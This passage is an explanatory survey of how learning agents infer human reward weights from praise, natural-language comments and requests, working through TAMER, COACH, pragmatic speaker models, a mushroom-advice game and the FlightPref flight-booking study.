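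A TAMER agent does not plan ahead. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences before saying "good". This makes learning fast and removes the need to work out which earlier actions led to a distant reward. But the agent learns which actions the trainer approves of, not what the trainer wants. If the coffee robot has heard "good" each time it turned left at the desk, it can't tell from that feedback how to weigh seconds against metres in a different room.

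COACH goes further and drops the prediction of praise too. In MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the trainer's signal directly changes how likely the agent is to repeat an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the method to larger networks, gives the rule in its simplest form. If h is the trainer's feedback, with values −1, 0 or 1, and π is the agent's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action, then the agent adjusts its parameters along

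h × ∇ log π(a | s)

A positive h makes the action more probable and a negative h makes it less so. Because people take time to react, both versions credit the feedback to an earlier moment, 0.2 seconds back for the 2017 robot and just over a second back for the 2019 agent.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot, which learned five behaviours around a ball and a cylinder in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew the algorithm, so the result shows what COACH can do with an expert trainer. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours with the same robot and features, but not the two that the trainer built up from parts.

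They also found a case where praise made a TAMER agent stop doing what it was praised for. They had taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a large number. When it later stayed still correctly, it got a single reward. Because that reward was smaller than the earlier total, the agent lowered its reward estimate for staying still and drove away.

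Sentiment regression can fail in the same way. After "Good job" and "B is bad", the learner in the worked example values A at 26.9. Suppose it then correctly collects only As and hears "Good job" again at ζ = 17. Because 17 is below the 26.9 it predicted, the praise lowers the weight on A to 20.5. The learner still values A above B here, but if two weights were close, milder praise could make it switch away from the better feature.

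### Does praise judge the action, the outcome or the improvement?

TAMER assumes that praise judges the action, and that the same action in the same situation earns the same verdict every time. Sumers and colleagues assume that it judges the run, through whatever features the run collected. COACH assumes that praise judges improvement over what the agent usually does. The technical name for that is the advantage:

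A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it just carries on as usual.

The coffee robot shows the difference. With w_d = 10 and w_t = 1, the short route past the laptop scores −4, the long way round scores −3, and a route in between scores −3.5. If the robot always takes the short route, the in-between route has an advantage of +0.5 and gets praise. Once the robot has learned to always take the long way round, the in-between route has an advantage of −0.5 and gets a complaint. The long way round then has an advantage of 0 and gets neither.

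MacGlashan and colleagues looked for this pattern in people. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing a green patch, and scored each step from −50 to 50 on a slider. In the first two rounds the dog was bad (it walked straight across the green), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest clean path). In the third round every dog took the detour, so its first step was the same for everyone. The average score for that step was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

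So people judge the same step differently depending on what came before, and a learner that ignores this will misread them. But the advantage does not fully match the results. When a dog that had always taken the detour took it again, its advantage was about 0 because it had not got any worse, yet people still punished it. They may have been comparing its path with the ideal one, or losing patience. The formerly bad dogs received positive feedback on average, but trainers varied widely (the standard deviation was 22), so "good" from any individual trainer could still be a verdict on the step itself.

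In the A and B game, this choice can flip the sign of a weight. Suppose the learner collected four Bs in the previous run, and three As and one B in this one. If "Good job" is read as praise for the run, the weights are (19.8, 6.6) as before, and the learner will pick up more Bs. If it is read as praise for the change, the target features are three more As and three fewer Bs, or (0.5, −0.5) after rescaling. The same 17 then gives weights of about (16.3, −16.3), and the learner avoids Bs.

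Sumers and colleagues also mention in a footnote that a teacher might be commenting on what the learner seems to believe. A teacher who watches the robot skirt the laptop might say "good" because the robot seems to have understood, even if its route was clumsy. A designer who doesn't know which kind of feedback a trainer will give could use a method that tolerates several. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a variant of COACH whose trainer's signal may be a reward, a verdict on the policy or an advantage. Such a method may be enough for an agent that only needs to behave well. A learner that has to recover weights must choose an interpretation because, as the A and B case shows, different interpretations imply that the person values different things.

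### Negative words in positive advice

A button press at least shows the agent whether the trainer is pleased. An agent learning from words has to infer this, and checking for words on a list is an unreliable way to do it. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, asked five people to explain how to play the video game Mario Bros. and used sentiment to sort their sentences into advice about what to do and warnings about what to avoid. Their scorer improved on a word list by taking account of sentence structure, but it was trained on film reviews.

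Sentences the scorer rated positive or neutral were usually advice, as intended, but only 47% of the free-form sentences it rated negative were warnings. For example, "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" tells Mario what to do, but a hole in the ground sounds bad. When the researchers prompted people to name one action for each object, almost every answer was advice, and the scorer still misclassified about half of them.

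Krening and colleagues fixed this by splitting each negative sentence into clauses and counting the sentence as advice if at least half of the clauses were not negative. For example, "There are holes in the ground" is negative and "you should jump over" is neutral, so a sentence made of both counts as advice. Accuracy on free-form explanations rose from 56% to 83%. Their default for neutral clauses is much like the pragmatic learner's, and they developed it four years earlier in a different game.

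A wrong sign did limited damage to their agent because it followed each piece of advice a set number of times and then relied on the points it earned in the game. It recovered even from advice that the researchers had designed to make it fail. A learner that infers reward weights from remarks gets its rewards from those remarks, so it has no separate score to correct a mistake. If the coffee robot hears "that coffee could ruin my laptop" and applies the negative tone to the whole run, it will mark down the speed and the smoothness along with the distance.

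### Language models in place of word lists

Language models have largely replaced word-list scorers, and the useful question is which parts of the old procedure they fix.

One problem is confusing liking something with wanting more of it. In the object game a feature was either present or absent, so positive sentiment always meant a higher weight. But if someone says "nice and slow", a learner with f on speed and a positive ζ will raise the weight on speed, when the person wants less of it. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) has a language model return a separate sentiment and level for each feature. One participant preferred a robot's path because it "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". The model returned positive sentiment with a high level for distance to humans, and positive sentiment with a low level for speed. The system then finds the moments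 in the preferred run where the robot was farthest from people and where it was slowest, and trains a reward network to score them highly. The equivalent in sentiment regression would be to flip the sign of f for speed.

The older learner also handles remarks about part of a run poorly. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) give the example "the start is good, but the end is bad" in *From Words To Rewards*, and point out that one sentiment score can't capture it. The older learner would have split this remark at the comma and scored each half, but its rule for evaluations would then have applied both scores to the whole run, so they would roughly have cancelled out.

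Their system gives a language model the person's comment, the path the agent took, and the names and positions of landmarks. The model first classifies the comment as an evaluation or a correction, because "to the left of the lamp is good" could be either. Then it marks individual squares of the map as good or bad. In a test where 26 people each tried to get an agent to follow a particular path, this method worked better after only four rounds of feedback than either spreading a single sentiment score over the whole run or having people choose between two runs.

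That result depended on telling people how to phrase their comments. Without guidance, participants referred to things the language model had no information about, such as a star that marked the end of the path on their screen. With guidance, the system did better in the early rounds than when it learned from the true score for each square, since a person can point to a good square that the agent has not yet visited. The labels also apply to particular squares, so the agent would need new ones if the path moved, whereas a weight on a feature carries over to a new map.

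People often mix several kinds of feedback in one utterance. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) uses a language model to separate "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!" into a score of −1 for the last move, a better move in its place, and a next move. Twelve people taught a small robot to fetch a cube this way and also with a two-button version of TAMER. The spoken version was over 70% more effective across the teaching sessions, and people gave less feedback as the robot improved. Because the spoken version also let people give instructions, the study can't show how much better praise alone became when spoken.

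*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system for people with paralysis. The user watches an assistive robot do a task with its default settings and then comments freely. A language model uses the comments, the user's medical background and the stages of the task to choose settings such as low, medium or high speed. These settings are easy to check, and the system doesn't have to assign a number to a vague reaction. But the settings lose the trade-offs that weights provide, because "low speed" doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable.

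*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing a comment to a single score loses most of its information, and that language models should train on the comment itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats this approach as its own field. The objection is strong against a single score for a whole answer but weaker against feature weights, which keep a separate number for each thing the person cares about and can be read and corrected afterwards. Using more of a comment also doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues trained language models on the content of users' feedback as well as on whether it was positive or negative, and found gains on short questions written for testing but none on longer, more complex ones.

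Sarcasm is still the worst case, because it reverses the sign of ζ. If the learner that values A at 26.9 and B at −15.5 picks up a B by mistake and the teacher types "lovely", the scorer returns 17 and the weight on B jumps to about +0.6. This undoes an explicit "B is bad", because with a noise variance of 0.5 the learner treats sentiment scores as almost always accurate. *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark that covers seven types of sarcasm, notes that language models generally did poorly at recognising it, and warns that an AI collaborator that misses it may react too little. Better models will catch more sarcasm, but the learner can also notice that the gap between the −15.5 it expected and the 17 it received is far too large for ordinary noise. It could then ask what the person meant before changing any weight.

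## When do people say what to do, and when do they say what they value?

Only 6% of the episodes in the chat game contained instructions, probably because an instruction like "top left" would be out of date as soon as the objects changed. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues built a mathematical model on a similar idea. People in the model choose between an instruction and a description based on how long the learner will have to act on its own. A learner that knows this can use the choice to infer what the person values.

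### Nine kinds of mushroom

The setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which an agent sees some options, picks one, collects its reward and moves on to a fresh set. Its picks don't affect what it sees next, so all it has to learn is what the options are worth. Here the options are mushrooms. Each has a colour and a texture, and its reward is the sum of two weights:

| Colour | Weight | Texture | Weight |
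|---|---|---|---|
| Green | +2 | Spotted | +1 |
| Red | 0 | Solid | 0 |
| Blue | −2 | Striped | −1 |

There are nine kinds of mushroom, from spotted green, worth 3 points, to striped blue, worth −3. Each patch holds three different kinds. A guide who knows the weights makes one remark to a tourist who doesn't, and the tourist then picks a mushroom.

An instruction names a mushroom, such as "take the spotted red one". Sumers and colleagues treat it as a partial policy, a rule that specifies what to do in only some situations. A tourist who takes the instruction literally picks the named mushroom wherever it grows and chooses at random in any patch without it.

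A description gives the weight of one feature, such as "green is worth +2". A literal tourist adopts that weight, has no particular expectations about the other features, and usually picks the mushroom that then looks best.

### Why "some" means "not all"

To work backwards from a remark, the learner needs a theory of how people choose their words. Sumers and colleagues start from the Rational Speech Acts model, which comes from cognitive science and has three parts. A literal listener (L₀) knows only what words mean in the dictionary. A speaker (S₁) picks the utterance that will work best on that listener. A pragmatic listener (L₁) asks what would have led such a speaker to say this:

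L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β U(u, w))

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

Here w is whatever the listener wants to know, which for the tourist is the weights. U measures how good an utterance is for the speaker's purposes, and β measures reliability, as before. The third line is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker model as the likelihood. In the standard version, U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth, so the speaker tries to be informative.

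Suppose there were three cookies, and the listener thinks it equally probable that Alice ate one, two or three. Alice says "I ate some of the cookies". "Some" is literally true in all three cases, so L₀ gives each a probability of one third. If she had said "all", L₀ would be certain that she ate three, because "all" is true only in that case.

With β = 1, Alice would therefore say "all" with probability ¾ and "some" with probability ¼ if she had eaten all three. If she had eaten one or two, "some" would be the only true option. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" weights the cases of one, two and three eaten 1 : 1 : ¼, so the probability that she ate all three drops from 33% to 11%.

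### Advice for one patch or for four

Sumers and colleagues change what the speaker wants. Their guide doesn't care how much the tourist knows, only how good the tourist's mushrooms are. The horizon, H, is the number of patches the tourist will visit after hearing the remark. The guide can see the first patch but not the others, so the value of a remark is

U = (1/H) × present + (1 − 1/H) × future

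where "present" is the tourist's expected reward in the visible patch and "future" is the average over all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). With the paper's settings for the literal tourist, three true remarks work out like this:

| Remark | Present | Future | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
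|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | **0.79** |

A tourist who follows the instruction is certain to get the best mushroom in this patch. But only one patch in three contains a spotted red mushroom, and the tourist picks at random in the others, so the instruction's future value is only 0.25. The remark about green doesn't help here, since nothing in the patch is green, but a tourist who hears it earns 1.28 on average in later patches. A tourist who knew every weight would earn 1.75.

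A guide should name the mushroom if the tourist is visiting one patch, and mention the spots if the tourist is visiting two. For four patches, the guide should talk about a colour that isn't in front of either of them. In the same way, someone standing next to the coffee robot might say "go round the back of the desk", but someone about to leave for a month would do better to say "I don't like hot drinks near my laptop".

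The instruction's relative usefulness falls quickly because the literal tourist doesn't apply it to other patches. A real person told to take the spotted red mushroom would probably look for spots, or for red, in the next patch. Sumers and colleagues also repeated the simulation with five mushrooms in a patch and found that instructions became more useful, because naming one feature often fails to single out the best of five.

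### When the learner doesn't know how far ahead the speaker is thinking

A learner that knows H can put this speaker into the third line of the model and infer the weights. It seldom will know H, so Sumers and colleagues have it infer H and the weights together:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ over H of S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

where s is the visible patch. To see how this works, suppose that the three remarks in the table were the only ones available and that β is 3. A guide with these weights would give the instruction 66% of the time to a tourist visiting one patch, and 18% of the time to a tourist visiting four. If the two itineraries were equally probable beforehand, hearing the instruction raises the probability of the single patch to 79%. Hearing "green is worth +2" cuts it to under 1%. Since the tourist doesn't know the weights either, the full calculation repeats this for every possible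 set of weights and adds up the results.

The learner can thus use the kind of remark to judge how far to generalise. After an instruction, it concludes mainly that the spotted red mushroom is better than the two next to it. After "spotted is worth +1", it concludes that spots are valuable in general, because a guide who was thinking ahead had reason to pick a fact that would stay useful.

The learner also makes inferences from what the guide leaves out. After "green is worth +2", it considers large positive or negative weights on any texture unlikely, since a guide would have wanted to mention them. The pragmatic learner in the chat game went further and lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher didn't mention. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a later study that uses the same mushrooms, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two options and say which features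 mattered. The learner treated the other features as irrelevant and generated extra comparisons in which the two options swapped values on those features while the preference stayed the same. It learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, and giving the extra detail did not significantly increase people's effort.

That reading could go wrong for the coffee robot. Suppose someone prefers the long way round (0.5 m from the laptop, 8 s) to the short route (0.1 m, 5 s) "because of the laptop". The learner adds a made-up pair in which the times are swapped and the person still prefers the long way. Whatever the weight on distance, the weight on time that best fits both pairs is zero. The robot would then accept any delay for one more centimetre of clearance, when the person may well mind the extra three seconds but think they are worth it to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

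### Ninety-nine guides

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept 99 after a quiz and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for 2,772 remarks in total. The screen showed the tourist's first patch and how many unknown patches would follow (none, one or three, so H was 1, 2 or 4). Participants chose from drop-down menus containing nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They could open a table of all the weights at any time, and they never saw what the tourists picked.

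Participants mostly gave instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was 2 or 4, as the model predicts. Nearly all of the 99 participants used both kinds (Sumers and colleagues report 96 in one place and 93 in another).

The researchers then gave the remarks to several simulated learners and calculated how much each would earn in an average future patch. In a second test, the learners used the remark as a starting point and went on to pick 25 mushrooms, learning from a slightly noisy reward after each one. Regret is the number of points they lost compared with always picking the best mushroom available. As Sumers and colleagues report it:

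| Learner | Future reward per patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single remark cut the learners' regret by about a fifth, even though they could easily have found the good mushrooms by themselves. Sumers and colleagues point out that they could have made the advice look more valuable by making the rewards noisier.

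Oddly, the learner that inferred H did better than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues suggest that this is because people didn't follow the theory exactly. If a guide is thinking about the visible patch when the tourist has three more to visit, the remark will have a narrower scope than the itinerary implies, and a learner that infers H can detect that. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The gap is 0.01. Sumers and colleagues set β to 3 after testing ten values on these same remarks, and with β at 2 the gap disappears to two decimal places. Their significance test also treats the 2,772 remarks as independent, although they came from 99 people. On regret, the learner that knew H did slightly better. The safer conclusion is that a learner does almost as well without knowing H, provided it doesn't fix H at the wrong value.

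The menus made all this much easier than it would be in a conversation. To calculate S₁, the learner needs a list of everything the guide could have said. There were 25 possibilities here, but nobody could list every possible remark about a robot's route past a desk. The learner also knew exactly which mushrooms each word referred to, which Sumers and colleagues list as a limitation. They had made the two kinds of remark take about the same effort by removing the neutral features and the value 0. In the chat game, a full instruction would have taken far more words than a description. The model has no term for that difference, so it can't distinguish a speaker who is thinking ahead from one who is saving effort.

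### The gain came from instructions

The literal learner averaged 0.79 and the learner that inferred H averaged 0.94, but the gain came entirely from instructions. Pragmatic reasoning added 0.42 points per patch on the 1,203 instructions and lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. A learner that reasoned pragmatically about instructions and read descriptions literally would have scored about 0.98, higher than any learner in the table.

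The gain is large partly because the comparison is weak: the literal learner infers no weights from an instruction and picks at random whenever the named mushroom is missing. In the 25-pick test, it also kept taking the named mushroom even after its own experience indicated that another was better, and in 57% of instructions the guide named a mushroom that wasn't the best overall.

The loss on descriptions comes from a wrong assumption about honesty. A guide who cares only about the tourist's mushrooms should exaggerate. In the patch above, "spotted is worth +2" is false, but it makes the tourist almost certain to take the spotted red mushroom, and at H = 2 it scores 0.81 against 0.67 for the truth. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency when they simulated an earlier version of the game in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. Speakers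 who cared only about the listener's reward in one set of three options told the truth 36% of the time. This rose to 53% when they considered all nine options together, and a speaker who always picked the best message became entirely truthful.

The human guides almost always gave the true number, but the pragmatic learner assumed that guides exaggerate. After the statement "spotted is worth +1", it still assigned a substantial probability to +2.

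A follow-up, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), reports two experiments on how people weigh truthfulness against usefulness. People cared about both and made graded trade-offs when the two conflicted. A speaker model that includes this trade-off should stop the learner from discounting honest descriptions, but it would still have to allow for some overstatement.

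Language models balance truthfulness and usefulness differently from people, which matters when they are used to simulate human teachers. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave seven models the guide's role. Prompting the models to reason before answering made most of them more useful to the tourist but less truthful, although GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful when they could choose which remark to make.

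### Is it safe to assume that people are teaching?

What a pragmatic learner infers depends on its model of the speaker. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake an ordinary person for a teacher or a teacher for an ordinary person. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply going somewhere might walk on either, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. So a robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes confident that grass is forbidden when it sees them walk on the pavement. If the person was just walking to work and grass is allowed, the robot has learned something false.

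They prove that when the person and the robot share the same goal, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. Call the ordinary person H₀ and the literal robot, which responds best to that person, R₀. The teacher H₁ adapts to R₀, and the teaching-minded robot R₁ responds best to the teacher. Since H₁ has adapted to R₀, H₁ with R₀ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀. Since R₀ is the best response to H₀, H₀ with R₀ does at least as well as H₀ with R₁.

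Milli and Dragan also tested this on demonstrations by 60 people, who walked across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would see their walk, and also earned the points the learner scored. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. As expected, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worst with people who weren't. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were teaching, though the difference wasn't significant.

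One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In a simulation with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching fell to 90%. That would still have left it ahead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a model that predicted their behaviour better didn't help either.

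Sumers and colleagues cite this result as their reason for inferring H, but their data only partly agree with the result. Assuming H = 4, which treats everyone as teaching for the long term, scored 0.91, against 0.83 for the more cautious H = 1. But the bolder assumption was usually close to the truth, because two thirds of the tourists were going on to other patches and the score counted only unseen patches. The result does hold for descriptions, where the learner that took them literally did better. The word "literal" also has different meanings in the two studies. Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers rewards from what it sees, while the literal tourist who hears an instruction infers nothing and is therefore much easier to beat.

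### Describing preferences without a table of weights

The mushroom guides could look up the right answer. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people describe preferences of their own. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote a description of their preferences for an AI agent, and finally chose between 13 new pairs. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 predict the new choices from different information:

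| What the model had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written description | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description the model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written description if they came from the trickier questions. Like an instruction, a choice picks out one option and leaves the learner to work out why. The last row suggests that words can convey most of what the choices do, but that people leave much of it out.

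This weakens the case for descriptions when the learner will have to act on its own. "Green is worth +2" generalises well because it is exactly right, but people who have to introspect give vaguer descriptions. The finding also casts doubt on the assumption that speakers know which remark will help most. Ellis and Huang let participants decide whether an agent should act on their description or on their choices. Among those for whom one worked better than the other, 56% picked the better one, not significantly more than chance. A person who gives the coffee robot a description may be thinking about next month, or may just find descriptions easier to give. However, attitudes to gambling are unusually hard to put into words, so these results may apply less to simple preferences like "keep hot drinks away from my laptop".

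## What does asking for one option reveal about lasting preferences?

A person's choices show much that a written description leaves out, but they don't include the reasons. Many ordinary requests contain both a choice and some description. Suppose someone looks at a list of flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The request picks out a flight with a particular price and arrival time, but mentions only the airline. If that flight is also the most expensive on the list, a learner that considers only the choice will treat it as evidence that the person likes expensive flights. A learner that also considers the words can account for the fact that the person could have said "the expensive one" and didn't.

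Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a learner that uses both clues. Like the Rational Speech Acts models, it contains a theory of how people choose their words, which supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The theory is a mixture of two motives:

p(u | w) = α p_action(u | w) + (1 − α) p_reward(u | w)

Lin and colleagues write θ for the weights w. The term p_action is the probability that a person with weights w would use the words u to get the flight they want now. The term p_reward is the probability that they would use those words to describe their tastes, regardless of which flights are listed. The number α, between 0 and 1, is how nearsighted the speaker is, and it plays a similar role to the horizon in the mushroom game.

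The first term has a structure of its own:

p_action(u | w) = Σ over τ of p_refer(u | τ) × p_opt(τ | w)

Here a trajectory τ is one flight. The factor p_opt is the probability that someone with weights w wants flight τ. It could follow the exponential rule used for the coffee robot, but customers nearly always asked for their best flight, so Lin and colleagues gave that flight a probability of 1. The factor p_refer is the probability of using these words to point to flight τ. It comes from a base listener, a program trained to match remarks to flights, and is high when the words would lead this listener to τ. The formula sums over all the flights, so the learner can update the weights without first determining which one the person meant.

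### Three flights and six possible customers

Suppose the list has a JetBlue flight at $400, a Delta flight at $250 and a Delta flight at $100. The two features are whether the airline is JetBlue (1 or 0) and the price, scaled so that $100 is 0 and $400 is 1. The weight on JetBlue can be 1, 0 or −1, and the weight on price can be 0.5 or −0.5, which makes six possible customers. The learner starts by assigning them equal probabilities. To keep the arithmetic short, the customer can make only four remarks: "the JetBlue flight", "the Delta flight", "the cheap one" and "the expensive one".

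The customer says "the JetBlue flight". Someone who wants the $400 flight could identify it by saying this or "the expensive one", so p_refer is ½ for that flight and 0 for the other two. For p_reward, let the probability of each remark rise exponentially with the weight it expresses, so people who love JetBlue tend to mention JetBlue.

| Weights (JetBlue, price) | Best flight | p_action | p_reward | Posterior, α = 1 | Posterior, α = 0 | Posterior, α = 0.5 |
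|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | JetBlue, $400 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| 1, −0.5 | JetBlue, $400 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| 0, 0.5 | JetBlue, $400 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| 0, −0.5 | Delta, $100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0% | 14% | 8% |
| −1, 0.5 | Delta, $250 | 0 | 0.07 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| −1, −0.5 | Delta, $100 | 0 | 0.07 | 0% | 4% | 2% |

At α = 1 the learner uses only the chosen flight. It assigns a 67% probability to the customer liking JetBlue and the same probability to the customer liking to pay more. At α = 0 it uses only the words, treated as a description, so it assigns 63% to JetBlue and leaves price at 50%. At α = 0.5 the probabilities are 65% and 58%.

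For a single remark, the mixed answer always lies between the other two. The formula assumes that the customer was either pointing or describing, so the learner averages the two conclusions, giving more weight to the reading under which the words were more probable. Here both readings fit the words about equally well.

Because of the leftover 8 points on price, if the next list has two Delta flights that differ only in price, this learner will book the more expensive one. The error comes from the flat prior, and Lin and colleagues suggest that future learners should begin with natural expectations, such as that people tend to prefer cheaper flights. With a prior that puts 90% on the customer preferring to pay less, the same remark at α = 0.5 raises the probability that they like paying more from 10% to only 13%.

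### When two flights fit the words

If the $250 flight is JetBlue instead of Delta, the prior is flat again, and the customer says "JetBlue, please", the request fits two flights. The learner considers the six customers again, with α = 1. Only the customer who likes JetBlue and prefers to pay less would want the $250 flight, and "JetBlue" is the only remark on the menu that could get it. Two customers would want the $400 flight, but "the expensive one" is a clearer way to ask for it, so each would say "JetBlue" with probability only ⅓.

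The posterior puts 60% on the first customer and 20% on each of the other two, so the probability that the customer meant the $250 flight is 60%. The probability that the customer likes paying more is now 40%, down from 67% after a nearly identical remark about the first list.

The learner's prior about the person's preferences also helps it identify which flight they meant. With the 90% prior on preferring to pay less, the probability that they meant the $250 flight rises to 93%. An assistant that first picked the most likely flight and then learned from it as if it were certain could not use the weights to revise its choice of flight.

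### The FlightPref game

Lin and colleagues collected real remarks with a game called FlightPref. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with one playing a customer and the other the customer's new assistant. Only the customer could see the reward weights, eight numbers drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Four applied to airlines (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest) and four to price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop and the time between landing and a meeting.

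In the first of six rounds, the customer said which of three flights they wanted. In each later round, three new flights appeared, and the assistant could either book one or ask for another remark. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20, so booking without asking made sense only if the assistant was at least 64% sure. Both players therefore gained if the customer's early remarks were useful in later rounds.

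The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, about three per game. Some only identify a flight, like "i like the flight that is $64", and some state a general preference, like "anything but american". Many are in between, like "one stop that is short", which identifies a flight on the list and also suggests what this customer cares about, but not how much.

The mushroom guides chose from a menu, but FlightPref customers could type anything, so Lin and colleagues used short remarks without numbers from their training data to stand in for everything else a customer might have said. Accuracy was 59.1% with this comparison to alternatives, but fell to 53.6% and 52.7% in two models that went straight from the words to the weights.

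To measure accuracy, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 random lists of three flights and counted how often the same flight scored highest under both the learner's average weights and the customer's true weights. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Learner | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Picks the better of the first two in each round, with hindsight | 62.9% |
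| Knows three of the eight weights exactly and nothing else | 60.2% |

After learning from the remarks, the combined learner performed about as well as one given three of the eight weights. It beat the action-only learner by 6.3 points and the reward-only learner by 1.3, a small but significant difference. In this game, most of the useful information came from treating remarks as descriptions.

The rules of the game probably explain part of this. Customers could see their preferences in a table on the screen, and they scored more when the assistant stopped needing to ask, so they had a reason to describe those preferences. Someone booking a single trip for themselves has no such table or incentive. Lin and colleagues also tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the pairs had understood each other best, and accuracy would probably be lower with customers who explain themselves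 badly. On the other hand, a current language model might raise accuracy, since both parts of the learner rely on BERT, a far weaker model from 2018.

The 62.9% comes from a learner that checks the action-only and reward-only estimates against the true weights, which a real learner wouldn't know, and keeps whichever did better. Choosing the better of two noisy estimates this way helps even when they differ only by chance, so the 3.8-point gap probably overstates what a real learner could gain by working out whether a customer was pointing to an option or describing their preferences.

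### Words early, choices later

The action-only learner was furthest behind at the start of a game and then caught up somewhat, while the combined learner's lead over the reward-only one generally grew. Lin and colleagues explain that customers tend to name their strongest likes and dislikes first, so one remark gives the learner the weights that matter most, whereas one chosen flight is consistent with many sets of weights. But customers keep naming the same features, so their later remarks add less, while each chosen flight is evidence about all eight features. In one of the paper's examples, the remark was informative about price and stops, and the chosen flight suggested that the customer also liked to land well before a meeting, which they hadn't mentioned.

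Choices can also show the size of a trade-off that people seldom state, as the delivery robot's two routes did for mud. A customer who takes JetBlue at $400 over an otherwise identical Delta flight at $100, and later takes Delta at $100 over JetBlue at $600, will pay between $300 and $500 extra for JetBlue. They may have said only "JetBlue" the first time and "Delta today" the second. A coffee robot could learn on the first day that distance matters from "I don't like hot drinks near my laptop". The routes the person asks for in different rooms would then gradually show how many extra seconds they will accept for each extra metre between the coffee and the laptop.

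The evidence for the later part of the pattern is thin. The combined learner was significantly better than the reward-only learner only after five or more remarks, and fewer than 50 rounds in the test set had that many. Those rounds are also unusual, since a customer gave a fifth remark only if the assistant kept asking questions or booking the wrong flight.

### "The cheap JetBlue flight"

Lin and colleagues end their analysis with a customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight". The customer may like JetBlue in general, or may want that flight for other reasons and mention JetBlue only to identify it. The same goes for "cheap".

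The list of flights sometimes helps show whether the customer cares about price. If it has two JetBlue flights, the customer needs "cheap" to say which one, so the word is weak evidence that they care about price. If it has only one, "JetBlue" would have been enough, so "cheap" more likely means that price matters to them. But people also add words they don't need, so this is only a clue.

The form of the sentence is an even less reliable guide. "The cheaper the better" sounds like a lasting preference, yet the action-only learner was 37 percentage points more accurate than the reward-only learner after this remark. The remark covers only one of the eight weights, and the flight that went with it was evidence about the rest. At the other extreme, a customer said they would "never fly with delta and american" if they had the choice, and that they liked long stopovers because they could rest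 or see the sights. After that remark, the reward-only learner was 52 points more accurate.

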